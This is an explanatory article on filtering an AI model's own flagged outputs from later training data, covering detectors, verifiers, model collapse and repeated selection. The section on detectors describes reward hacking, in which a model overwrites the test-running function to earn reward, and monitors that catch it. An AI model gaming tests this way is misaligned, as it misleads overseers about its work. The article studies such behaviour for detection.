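# Filtering a Model's Own Flagged Outputs out of Future Training Data

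## How a model's outputs return to training and how they are flagged

Filtering flagged outputs means running an automatic detector over AI-generated texts, images or transcripts, and removing or giving less weight to what it flags before a later model trains on the data. Developers do this because AI-generated material ends up in later models' training data, sometimes by accident and sometimes by design.

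Suppose a chatbot explains in 2024 how to prune an old apple tree, and the user pastes the explanation into a gardening forum without mentioning the chatbot. In 2026 a web crawler copies the forum page into a corpus for a new model. A detector estimates a 0.93 probability that a machine wrote the text. The filter removes the explanation because this score is above the developer's cut-off of 0.9, without checking whether the advice is good. If the user had reworded a couple of sentences, the score might have been 0.8, and the new model would have trained on the explanation.

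### The routes back

The forum post came back through a web crawl, a route nobody plans. Crawlers copy what people publish, and Kahan (2026) reported for the Israeli news site ynet that a study of half a million pages attributed a third of new web content to AI. The pages carry no reliable record of who or what wrote them. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the person assembling the data usually has text from many unrecorded sources and must choose what to do with it before paying for any training.

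Developers also add machine-made text to training data deliberately. For Arcee's Trinity models, the company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens (word fragments, the units in which language models read text), according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of them came from rephrasing web documents that DatologyAI had picked for quality. The developer knows where such synthetic data came from but not which items are worth keeping. A common solution is rejection sampling, which means generating more items than needed and keeping those that pass a check. For *Marathoner* (2026), a project on agents that work for very long stretches, researchers had the Chinese model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks, using three different agent programs. They kept an attempt only if its result passed every unit test (a small automatic check on what a piece of software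 does). That left 14,159, 13,583 and 13,078 attempts, each about a quarter of the number of tasks, to train a smaller model.

Reinforcement learning also produces outputs that can be reused as training data. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, runs reinforcement learning, then rejection sampling, then ordinary fine-tuning on the samples that were kept. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports about 600,000 reasoning samples, limited to correct ones, plus about 200,000 samples on other subjects. Alibaba and Xiaomi used much the same process for their Qwen 3 and MiMo models, according to the textbook *Reinforcement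 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents in the physical world, drew four rollouts per question from a model that had been through reinforcement learning, kept those whose answers scored above a threshold, and used them to train a new model from the earlier pre-training checkpoint. The new model learns the reasoning without going through that round of reinforcement learning. Unwanted habits can be passed on in the same way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic from rewarded rollouts into fine-tuning data, which the company later filtered.

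The remaining route is logged conversations, which contain both the user's words and the model's replies, so a developer who trains on whole logs also trains on the model's outputs. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, expected data on people's interactions with language models to become more valuable as machine-generated text filled the web, though that value lies mostly in the users' words.

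### Three kinds of detector

An origin detector estimates whether a machine or a person made an item. A verifier checks whether a synthetic item is correct, or good enough, to train on. A conduct monitor checks a model's output for misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task. These tools can easily give different results for the same item. For example, an origin detector should flag a model's correct proof as machine-made, but a verifier should accept it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses a coding environment where the model could collect its reward by overwriting the function that runs the tests. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high training score through a flaw in the scoring. Since the cheating program passes the official check, only a conduct monitor has a chance of catching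 it.

Many origin detectors are statistical. They use a reference language model to measure how predictable a text's words are, since, as Myakala and colleagues explain, generated text tends to be unusually predictable. Other origin detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, built theirs on small pre-trained language models, under 200 million parameters, because the detector has to process an enormous corpus efficiently. The network produces one raw number per text, which a sigmoid function maps to a value between 0 and 1. Watermarking works only if the generator's owner has switched it on. The generator then adds a statistical signal to the text as it writes, and a matching test checks for that signal afterwards.

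A verifier needs something to check against. Code has unit tests and mathematics often has a known final answer; for a news summary the check may be a comparison with a human-written one, or another model's opinion. An experiment by Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, shows what there is to gain. They trained a small network to predict the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, a task where a computer can work out the right answer. The network's first-choice prediction came within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of test matrices. When the researchers had it produce fifty candidates and gave credit for the best one, the figure rose to 60.4%. When the network's own confidence did the choosing among the fifty, it was 19.2%. The good answers were there, but the network's confidence was no guide to which ones they were. (The 60.4% is a ceiling, because picking the best candidate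 required the true answer.)

Wong and colleagues used two kinds of conduct monitor. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and gives a score between 0 and 1. A judge is a second, usually larger, language model that reads the output along with a description of the task and of cheating in general, and gives a score from 0 to 10. They left the specific loophole out of the judge's instructions because a developer usually won't know it in advance.

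### Thresholds and errors

Flagging outputs by score requires a threshold, which is usually set by deciding how many false positives to accept. Wong and colleagues set theirs at the point where the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent examples in a validation set. Myakala and colleagues score whole collections of documents rather than single ones. They calibrate on text from before text generators became widespread and set the threshold at the score that only 5%, or 1%, of clean samples would exceed. A naive version of this threshold flagged clean text at four times the stated rate, so they had to change how they estimated it.

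A false positive is an item that should be kept but is flagged, and the false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of items that should be kept. A false negative is an item that should be flagged but isn't. Which items should be flagged depends on the detector. For an origin detector, a false positive is a person's essay marked as machine-made, while for a verifier it is a right answer marked wrong. Feng and colleagues describe a verifier by two keep rates, the probability that it keeps a correct item and the probability that it keeps an incorrect one. The first is one minus the false-positive rate, and the second is the false-negative rate. A perfect verifier has keep rates of 1 and 0, while without filtering both are 1.

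Even when a detector's error rates are low, a large share of the pages it flags can be human writing. Suppose machines wrote 10% of a million crawled pages, and a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the human ones. It would flag 80,000 machine pages and 45,000 human pages, so more than a third of the flagged pages would be human writing.

Calibration is separate from these errors. A detector is well calibrated if, among all the texts it scores at 0.8, about 80% are machine-made. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and part of the correction that Drayson and colleagues apply is to divide the raw score by a fitted constant before converting it to a value between 0 and 1. With a constant of 2, a raw score of 4 becomes 0.88 instead of 0.98. The order of the texts doesn't change, so a developer who drops the highest-scoring 5% drops the same texts either way. Calibration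 matters when the developer uses the scores to set how much weight each text gets.

### What to do with a flagged item

The simplest way to handle a flagged output is to drop it. In reinforcement learning, this is called screening, and it keeps the flagged rollout out of the training update, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalized for it. Down-weighting is a gentler option. Drayson and colleagues use a detector's score to resample their corpus, so that text that is probably human appears more often and text that is probably machine-generated appears less often, without a hard cutoff.

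A developer can also rewrite the item. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work that corrects synthetic data with a function built on expert knowledge, and Drayson and colleagues cite a method that edits individual tokens. A developer can instead label the item, attaching a marker without changing the content, so that the next model can learn from the content and still have some way to tell the two sources apart.

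The last option is to train against the flagged item, using it as an example of what to avoid. Wong and colleagues do this by applying a penalty whenever the monitor flags an output. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a model's own verified answers, describes research that similarly splits the training signal into reinforcing correct samples and penalising incorrect ones.

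Feng and colleagues object to a general policy of dropping synthetic data because they think it contains a lot of useful information. They favor selecting from it instead. Whether machine origin alone is a reason to remove a text depends largely on how seriously one takes model collapse.

### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues made the term "model collapse" famous with their paper in *Nature* in July 2024. Their experiment is now dated because the model was small and the set-up artificial, but researchers still dispute it in later work. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model predict the next 64 after each block, and combined the predictions into an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that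 dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. Fine-tuning lowered the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When the researchers kept none of the original text, later generations did 20 to 28 points worse. When they mixed a random 10% of it back in at every generation, the damage was minor. Real data used this way is called reference data. Given a passage about the building of medieval parish churches, the first model continued with some muddled architectural history, and the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise distinguishes loops with no real data, which end in a single repeated outcome, from mixed loops, which stay safe while the synthetic share is small enough for the task.

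Shumailov and colleagues trace the decline to finite samples, models too simple for the data, and imperfect learning procedures. Finite samples alone would be enough to cause it. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 documents will miss it about 37% of the time, and a model that exactly reproduces a sample without the fact cannot bring it back. Rare content, the "tails" of the distribution, therefore disappears first, a stage the paper calls early collapse. In late collapse, the outputs barely resemble the original data and usually vary much less.

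The run with no original text follows the replace design, in which each generation trains only on the previous one's outputs. In the accumulate design, old data stays and each generation's outputs are added to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by training small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Under replace, the error on held-out stories rose over the generations. Under accumulate, it stayed level or fell. Accumulating also gives later models more training data, so the researchers tested replace with an all-synthetic dataset that grew at the same pace. The error still rose, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so keeping the starting data protected these models even though that data was itself synthetic. However, a face generator got slowly worse even under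 accumulate, and details such as glasses disappeared from its faces.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) calls the replace design highly unrealistic for models that learn from the web, because nobody deletes existing web data after each training run. (The two papers share authors, so they are not independent evidence.) Replace is more realistic when a team fine-tunes only on a previous model's samples. An intermediate design keeps all the data but trains each generation on a fixed-size sample from the pool. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this design accumulate-subsample and describes it as a way to save computing costs, so it is probably the most realistic of these designs.

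Whether a result counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some concern error on real data. Others concern changes in the model's outputs, such as shrinking variety, missing rare cases or invented content, and one concerns whether additional data still helps as much as it used to. In one image experiment from 2023, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped growing. Qiao and colleagues use the term for shrinking variance, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

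Model collapse here means the loss of rare content, diversity or accuracy over the generations of a self-consuming loop, in which each model trains partly or wholly on the outputs of earlier ones. The definition covers more than accuracy because a filter can keep accuracy steady while diversity falls, and the filter would count as a success under a definition based only on error. Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic versions are unlikely but still expect some of the rare content in real data to be lost, and they leave open how much and how fast.

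## Theory: what one pass of filtering does to a corpus

Filtering alone can make a corpus lose rare content, because it removes some items and changes the proportions of those it keeps. A short formula gives the size of this effect.

### The reweighting formula

Let p(x) be the share of item x in the original corpus, and let k(x) be its keep rate, the probability that the filter lets x through. If you draw a document at random and run the filter on it, the probability that the document is x and also survives is p(x) times k(x). Adding these products over all items gives Z, the fraction of the whole corpus that survives. Dividing by Z makes the new shares add up to one, so the share of x in the filtered corpus is

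p(x)k(x)/Z

*Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) gives the same formula for samples drawn from a generator and calls the keep rate an acceptance function.

An item's share of the corpus grows if its keep rate is above the average, Z, and shrinks if it is below. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of recipes and poems, and a filter keeps 90% of the recipes and 45% of the poems. The filtered corpus has two recipes for every poem, and a model that learns it faithfully will write them in the same ratio. A filter that kept 45% of both would leave the mix unchanged, though it would remove more than half the corpus. The change in the mix therefore depends only on the ratio between keep rates. Filtering also can't restore an item that is missing from the corpus, because a share of zero stays at zero.

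People filter in this way when they pick favourites. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, the user picks one to enlarge, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged ones. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) give each picture x a reward r(x) and assume the user picks it with a probability proportional to e^r(x). One round of picking then multiplies each picture's share by less than the number of options, so with four options no picture can become more than four times as common. With very many options, if one picture's reward is one point higher than another's, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

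### A thousand documents

Suppose machines wrote 350 of the 1,000 documents in a corpus and people wrote the other 650. A minority of the human authors, group B, write in a style that the origin detector tends to mistake for a machine's. They wrote 65 of the documents, and the remaining human authors, group A, wrote 585. At rates invented for this example, the detector catches 90% of the machine text and wrongly flags 2% of group A's documents and 20% of group B's. The developer drops every flagged document.

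| | Documents before | Keep rate | Documents after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 585 | 98% | 573.3 | 58.5% | 86.8% |
| Group B | 65 | 80% | 52 | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Machine | 350 | 10% | 35 | 35% | 5.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 66% | 660.3 | 100% | 100% |

The filter cuts machine text from 35% of the corpus to about 5%, as intended. It also discards 24.7 human documents on average, and 13 of those come from group B, whose share of the human text falls from 10% to 8.3%. A developer could easily miss this drop because the overall false-positive rate is only 3.8%, and group B's share of the whole corpus rises as machine text is removed.

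*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) derives a formula for the human share of a corpus after an origin detector has filtered it. With the numbers used here, the formula also gives 94.7%. The analysis assumes that the detector's errors don't depend on a document's content. Under that assumption, filtering preserves the proportions within the human writing, but in this example the proportions of groups A and B change.

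An origin detector can be only as accurate as the difference between human and machine text allows. The share of human text it flags plus the share of machine text it misses must be at least one minus the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The detector in the example has error rates of 3.8% and 10%, so it is possible only if the distance is at least 0.86. If a better generator reduced the distance to 0.3, a detector that flagged 5% of human text would miss at least 65% of machine text. Filtering would then cut the machine share of the corpus from 35% to 27% at best.

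Filtering also shrinks the corpus. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's simplified setting, a language model is a table of next-word probabilities estimated by counting. Its error consists of a sampling error, which is inversely proportional to the size of the corpus, and an inherited error, which equals the previous model's error times the square of the machine share. In the example, filtering reduces the inherited error from 12% of the previous model's error to 0.3%, but raises the sampling error by half because only 660 documents are left.

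Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the previous model. If it learned from 1,000 human documents, each counted as one observation, then by their formula the next model's error is 1.12 times the previous one's without the filter and 1.52 times with it, so filtering makes the next model worse. Filtering would help in a single round only if the previous model had learned from fewer than about 230 documents. This calculation probably understates the harm from machine text, since a model that estimates by counting has none of the errors that Shumailov and colleagues trace to overly simple models and imperfect training. But it shows that removing machine text can hurt even when the detector is good.

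### The machine text that gets through

The 35 surviving machine documents are the ones that this particular detector scored as most human, not a random tenth of the original 350. Running the same detector over the filtered corpus would remove none of them, because their scores haven't changed.

Research on generative adversarial networks, image generators trained against a detector of fake images, explains what such filtering can achieve. Suppose a perfect detector, trained on equal numbers of real and generated items, gives an item a probability D of being real. According to *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), D/(1−D) is the item's frequency in real data divided by its frequency in generated data. For example, an item that scores 0.2 is a quarter as common in real data as in generated data.

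*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) describes a filter that keeps each generated item with a probability proportional to its frequency in real data divided by its frequency in the generator's output. The generator's frequencies cancel out, so the surviving items have the same distribution as real data. However, the filter may have to reject most of the output. If some kind of content is 50 times as common in real data as in the generator's output, the filter can keep at most one in 50 of all generated items. If the generator never produces that content, no keep rates can make the surviving items match real data.

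A text filter with a cut-off is much cruder than this. The outputs it keeps resemble human writing only in what the detector measures, such as how predictable the words are, and may still be wrong or dull. They are also likely to be harder for the next detector to flag, at least if it measures similar things.

### How many wrong answers a verifier can let through

With a verifier, the worry is that wrong answers will get through and mislead the next model. Feng and colleagues prove how many is too many for a task with two possible labels. A generator labels each item and gets some of them wrong. The verifier's two keep rates are φ (phi) for correct labels and ψ (psi) for wrong ones, and a new classifier trains on what is left. Given unlimited data, the classifier matches the best possible one whenever the generator's error rate is below

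p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

They call p* the breakdown point. Above it, the classifier learns the labels the wrong way round and its accuracy drops to zero.

The breakdown point, p*, is the generator error rate at which equal numbers of correct and wrong labels survive the filter. When φ is 0.9 and ψ is 0.3, p* is 0.75. Suppose the generator mislabels 700 of 1,000 items. The verifier keeps 270 of the 300 correct labels and 210 of the 700 wrong ones, so most survivors are correct and training succeeds. If the generator mislabels 800, 180 correct and 240 wrong labels survive, and training fails. Without a filter the breakdown point is 0.5, and a perfect verifier raises it to 1.

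The two keep rates depend partly on whether the verifier makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose the generator mislabels 30% of items, and the verifier is a second classifier that is wrong on 20% and keeps the labels it agrees with. If their mistakes are unrelated, φ is 0.8, ψ is 0.2 and the breakdown point is 0.8. If the verifier shares half of the generator's mistakes, ψ rises to 0.5 and the breakdown point falls to 0.65, even though the verifier is equally accurate. A verifier that always agrees with the generator is useless because it keeps every label.

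The theorem relies on several idealisations:

- The data is unlimited. Keep rates of 0.09 and 0.03 give the same breakdown point as 0.9 and 0.3, even though that verifier throws away 91% of the correct items. With a finite dataset this would be a serious loss.
- The filter decides on each item independently of the others, which rules out removing near-duplicates.
- The new model is a simple linear classifier, the two labels are equally common, and the verifier is equally good at both.
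- Items with the same true label are all about equally similar to each other, so training works much like a majority vote within each label.

I would worry most about the last one.

Real mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose 100 of 10,000 programming answers involve leap years, the generator gets 60 of those wrong, and the verifier has no test for leap years. All 60 pass the filter along with the 40 correct ones. The next model may well learn the wrong rule for leap years, even though the verifier's overall keep rates look excellent.

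### Filtering answers also filters questions

Even filtering with a perfect verifier changes which questions the next model sees. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems, and succeeds nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. Keeping only correct attempts changes the ratio of easy to hard examples from one to one to nine to one. Keeping at most one correct attempt per problem would help a lot, but a problem with a 10% success rate would still drop out about 35% of the time because all ten attempts would fail.

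Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a related effect in linear regression. A model fitted to real data generates answers with random noise added, and a verifier accepts those within a set distance of the truth. If the noise is small compared with the model's own error, a strict verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already answered well, and retraining on them teaches it little. With more noise, some answers land closer to the truth than the model's best guess, and the verifier can pick those out, but too much noise raises the error again.

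They also found that a stricter verifier isn't always better, even though theirs measures errors exactly. When retraining updates only some of the model's parameters, as cheaper fine-tuning methods do, the error first falls and then rises as the threshold tightens. The fixed parameters contribute errors, and a stricter threshold leaves fewer samples to average them out. Real verifiers also have biases. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) describes a trade-off in which filtering reduces random variation but can pull the model towards the verifier's own errors, so filtering helps only while the reduction in variation is the larger effect.

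### When a smaller set beats the full one

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extend Feng and colleagues' theory to filters that also select items by difficulty. Each item lies on one side of a boundary between two labels, and items near it count as hard. They simulated small and large datasets with strong and weak generators, and compared keeping the hardest items with keeping a random selection. Using all the data was best in every combination except a large dataset with a strong generator, where discarding most of it was best.

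In the runs with a weak generator, however, the filter was no more accurate than the generator. A better filter can change the result. In a regression version of the theory, filtering could make up for some of an imperfect generator's error, and the lowest error in the simulations came from discarding almost all the data.

Once a developer has decided how much data to keep, they must choose which items to keep. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that, with abundant data and an excellent filter, keeping the hardest items is best when the generator is also excellent, and keeping the easiest is best when it is poor. This is geometrically plausible, because a generator with a slightly misplaced boundary mislabels items near the true boundary. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that the best choice also depends on the quantity of data, with a slightly modified keep-hard rule best when data is plentiful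 relative to the number of dimensions and keep-easy best when it is scarce.

Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain conflicting results on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Other teams had fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-32B on worked solutions. Across the whole competition, the model scored 53.3% after training on 59,000 examples and 56.7% after training on 1,000 chosen from that set. On the hardest questions, more data generally helped, with scores of 28.4% after 1,000 examples, 52.1% after 10,000 and 64.9% after a million. Dohmatob and colleagues propose that the model was a strong generator for most AIME questions and a weak one for the hardest.

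The explanation is plausible, but the results are a weak test of it because it was proposed after they were known. The results on hard questions also come from datasets that differ in source as well as size, and one with 114,000 examples scored only 47.9%, below the set of 10,000.

Their experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is more convincing because they varied the amount of data themselves. One image classifier both labelled the pictures and selected which to keep. Keeping the easy pictures worked better when the classifier had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. In the second case, the new model performed nearly as well as one trained on the true labels.

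If this carries over to language models, rejection sampling may suit weak generators better than strong ones. It favours easy problems whether or not the developer wants it to, and a strong generator with plenty of data would probably learn more from the hard problems that the filter makes rarer.

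## Theory: what happens when filtering is repeated over model generations

A small difference between keep rates does more damage when the same filter runs on every generation's output. Suppose each model reproduces its training data perfectly and the filter never changes. Every round then multiplies an item's share by its keep rate again, so after t rounds the share of item x is proportional to

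p₀(x)k(x)^t

where p₀(x) is its share of the original corpus.

In a corpus where 10% of the texts are in a regional dialect, a filter might keep each dialect text with probability 0.90 and each other text with probability 0.95. The first round would lower the dialect's share to 9.5%, a change few developers would notice. The share would fall to 6.1% after ten rounds and about 1% after 44.

Reference data limits the loss. If half of each generation's training data is unfiltered text from the original corpus and the other half is filtered model output, the dialect's share settles near 9.5%. It settles because the filter removes a roughly constant fraction of the remaining dialect each generation, while the reference data adds back a fixed amount. With 10% reference data the share settles at 6.9%, and with 1% it settles at 1.6%.

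### Fixed and moving thresholds

The formula gives steady shrinkage only if keep rates are graded, as when a developer resamples a corpus by detector score. With a fixed cut-off, each text's keep rate is either 1 or 0, and raising 1 or 0 to a higher power changes nothing. If the cut-off always rejects the same tenth of the dialect texts and the same twentieth of the others, then with an ideal learner the dialect's share falls to 9.5% in the first round and stays there.

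This protection disappears if the developer resets the threshold each round. A rule such as "keep the top 10%" discards 90% of the output however good it is. If each model learns its filtered training data perfectly, only the top 0.1% of the original content is left after three rounds.

Imperfect learning has a similar effect even when the threshold is fixed, because a real model doesn't reproduce a sharp cut. Suppose a model always fits a bell curve to its data, the original standard deviation is 1, and the filter removes everything more than 2 units from the centre. The first cut reduces the standard deviation to 0.88. The tails of the newly fitted curve extend past the cut-off again, so the second round removes them and reduces the standard deviation to 0.82. After five rounds it is 0.72. The shrinkage continues but slows down, because less of the curve lies outside the cut-off each time.

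The way a developer samples from the model can also introduce selection into the loop. At low temperature, a common setting, a model produces its most likely outputs more often than its own probabilities imply. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that, under idealised training, repeating this process makes a single output dominate the dataset from almost any starting point.

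### Picking favourites for many generations

Ferbach and colleagues study the Midjourney kind of selection over repeated retraining, with K pictures to choose from each time. When K is very large, e^r replaces the keep rate in the iterated formula, where r is the picture's reward. If one picture's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities grows by about 11% in one round, by a factor of 2.7 over ten rounds, and by a factor of 148 over fifty.

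The expected value of e^r rises every round, by at least

((K−1)/K) × Var(e^r)/e^r*

where r* is the highest reward within the initial model's reach. The variance appears in this formula because selection needs differences to work on. If all pictures had the same reward, picking favourites would change nothing. But the average can never exceed e^r*, so the increases have to add up to a finite amount, and the variance must therefore shrink to zero.

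In the limit, only the pictures with the highest reward remain. If the initial model gave these pictures a nonzero total probability, they keep their original proportions relative to one another. How much diversity remains therefore depends on how many pictures share the highest reward. A fixed yes/no filter preserves more diversity because everything that passes has the same reward, so all of it remains.

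The same result can be read as a form of preference tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer typically maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original, which measures how far the tuned model's distribution has moved from the original one. The solution has shares proportional to p₀(x)e^(r(x)/β). With large K, t rounds of picking give shares proportional to p₀(x)e^(t·r(x)), so the two match when β is 1/t. Ten generations of picking correspond to a β of 0.1, and a hundred to 0.01. A developer who tunes a model on purpose can choose β and stop, but under repeated picking the penalty weakens automatically with every generation.

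Real users disagree with each other and choose inconsistently. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add both kinds of variation to the model. The loop still concentrates on the items with the highest average appeal, measured as the average of e^r with individual differences included. They also show that the outcome is unstable without reference data. If two items tie, both survive, but an arbitrarily small advantage for one eventually eliminates the other. This result mainly describes the very long run, since an advantage of 0.001 would take about 2,300 rounds to change the ratio between them tenfold.

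### How much reference data is enough

Ferbach and colleagues then mix λ parts of curated output with one part of reference data in each generation. If λ is below 1/(K−1), the KL divergence from the reference data never exceeds −log(1−λ(K−1)). The bound holds because one round of picking among K options can multiply a picture's share by at most K. With four options and λ at 0.2, five-sixths of the training data is reference data, and no picture can become more than 2.5 times as common as in the reference data. The expected value of e^r still ends up higher than it started.

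With four options, the guarantee holds only if the reference share is above three-quarters. Zhao and colleagues reach the same threshold with a different argument. They show that if the reference share is above 1−1/K, where K is the number of options, the loop converges geometrically to a single possible endpoint. Few developers could meet this requirement, and it gets stricter as the number of options grows. But the condition is only sufficient. In the dialect example, the keep rates differ so little that even 10% reference data preserves most of the dialect.

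An experiment by Ferbach and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, suggests that less can be enough. They started from a generator trained on the 50,000 training pictures. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 more, selected 2,500 using rewards from an image classifier, and retrained the generator. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator predictably ended up producing almost only aeroplanes.

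In the other version, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward wasn't tied to any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the class proportions drifted further apart with each round. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off. A fairly accurate classifier, right on 92% of test pictures, was enough to cause the drift.

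### Convergence to a biased verifier

The theory of selecting preferred outputs has no notion of a wrong answer, so it can't be used to determine whether the loop makes a model more accurate. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* studies that question for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from several inputs and the goal is to recover the true coefficients. The verifier has its own coefficients, which the paper calls its "knowledge center". It accepts synthetic answers that are close enough to what those coefficients predict.

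Suppose the current model's predictions are on average too low by the verifier's standard. The verifier rejects more of the low answers than the high ones, so the accepted answers are higher on average than the model's full set of answers, and the next model predicts higher values. Wherever the model starts, its coefficients move towards the verifier's. The paper proves that the expected squared distance between the two sets of coefficients shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of accepted samples keeps growing.

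In an invented example with one coefficient, the true value is 2.0, the verifier's value is 2.1, and the first model's estimate is 1.7. Each round removes 30% of the remaining distance to the verifier's value, so the next four estimates are 1.82, 1.90, 1.96 and 2.00. A developer who checked accuracy over these four rounds would see it improve every time, but later rounds move the estimate past the true value and towards 2.1. If the first model's estimate had been 2.05, filtering would have made it worse from the first round.

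A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point. Strictness therefore doesn't compensate for bias in the long run, although it affects how much a single round helps. With an unbiased verifier, the model converges to the truth, but only over many rounds, because one round leaves some of the original model's error even with infinitely many accepted samples. In the paper's experiments, image and text generators improved early and then plateaued, which fits the theory.

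This theory's main weakness is that it measures quality as distance from one correct set of coefficients. The paper acknowledges that natural language may have no single true model. A text generator could therefore come closer to a verifier's standard of correctness while losing variety, which the theory does not measure.

### Selection against a narrow reference

Qiao and colleagues study variety directly under the accumulate design, where old data stays in the pool. Without a filter, this design is very stable. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) analysed models that fit a bell curve to all the data so far and then add a new batch. With 100 items per batch, the expected variance never falls below 98% of its original value.

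In the filtered version, each generation produces a surplus of candidates and keeps a fixed fraction, those nearest to some target, such as the average of the few real records that one hospital holds. Qiao and colleagues prove that the pool's mean converges to the target and its variance to zero, even though the original data stays in the pool. This happens because each new batch varies less than the pool it joins, and the original data becomes a shrinking share of that pool.

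The decline follows a power law: the variance after t generations is at most proportional to t^−ψ for some positive constant ψ. This is much slower than exponential decay because a new batch makes up only about 1/t of the pool at generation t, so it can reduce the variance by only about ψ/t of its current value. In one dimension, if the filter keeps the quarter of candidates nearest to the centre, ψ is about 0.97, and the variance falls to about a tenth of its original value after ten generations and about a hundredth after a hundred.

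Qiao and colleagues blame narrow references for the collapse, but their theorem would hold even if the target were the exact centre of the true distribution, because the quarter of the candidates nearest to any point is less varied than the whole. Selecting items for their closeness to a point causes the loss of variance, while a narrow reference determines where the model ends up.

Their image experiments test both ingredients together. They trained a generator on 50,000 pictures (for CIFAR-10), then divided the real data among ten parties so that each party's reference set was unrepresentative. In each round, they generated four candidates for every picture they kept, added the kept pictures to a pool, and trained on a sample from the pool. The scores below are Fréchet Inception Distances between generated and real pictures after ten rounds; lower is better.

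| How the pictures were selected | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Nearest to the reference's centre | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Matching the reference's covariance | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Nearest to the centres of clusters | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Remedy: one shared average reference | 85 | 69 | 75 |
| Remedy: a separate stand-in for each party | 71 | 65 | 69 |

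On the two datasets of varied objects, two of the three ordinary filters did worse than random selection. On faces, all three did better, probably because faces are so similar that even a biased set is a useful guide. The ordinary filters also helped when every party had a representative sample. On CIFAR-10, recall, which measures how much of the real variety the generator covers, was 0.48 with random selection and 0.35 with selection by closeness to the centre.

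Under the proposed remedy, the parties build a common reference without showing each other their records. Each party computes distributions that lie partway between its own data and a shared stand-in, and sends only those. In one version, the common reference is a single average of all the parties' data, which they can reuse every round. In the other, each party scores every candidate against its own stand-in, and the selection rule favours a set that serves all of them. Both versions beat every other method on this measure. They score a candidate by its effect on the match between whole distributions instead of its distance from a point, which probably explains much of their success. Neither has a formal privacy guarantee, and if most of the parties share a bias, the common reference will have it too.

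The experiments leave the original training pictures out of the pool, so they test filtering with accumulated synthetic data. A developer who kept the real pictures would probably see less damage.

### Several models, and preferences that shift

On the web, models train on each other's outputs as well as their own. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that each train on a mixture of real data, unfiltered synthetic data and synthetic data that users have picked. If both mixtures contain enough real data, the two models settle at a single stable point. Their average reward then differs from that of models trained only on real data by an amount at most proportional to the synthetic share.

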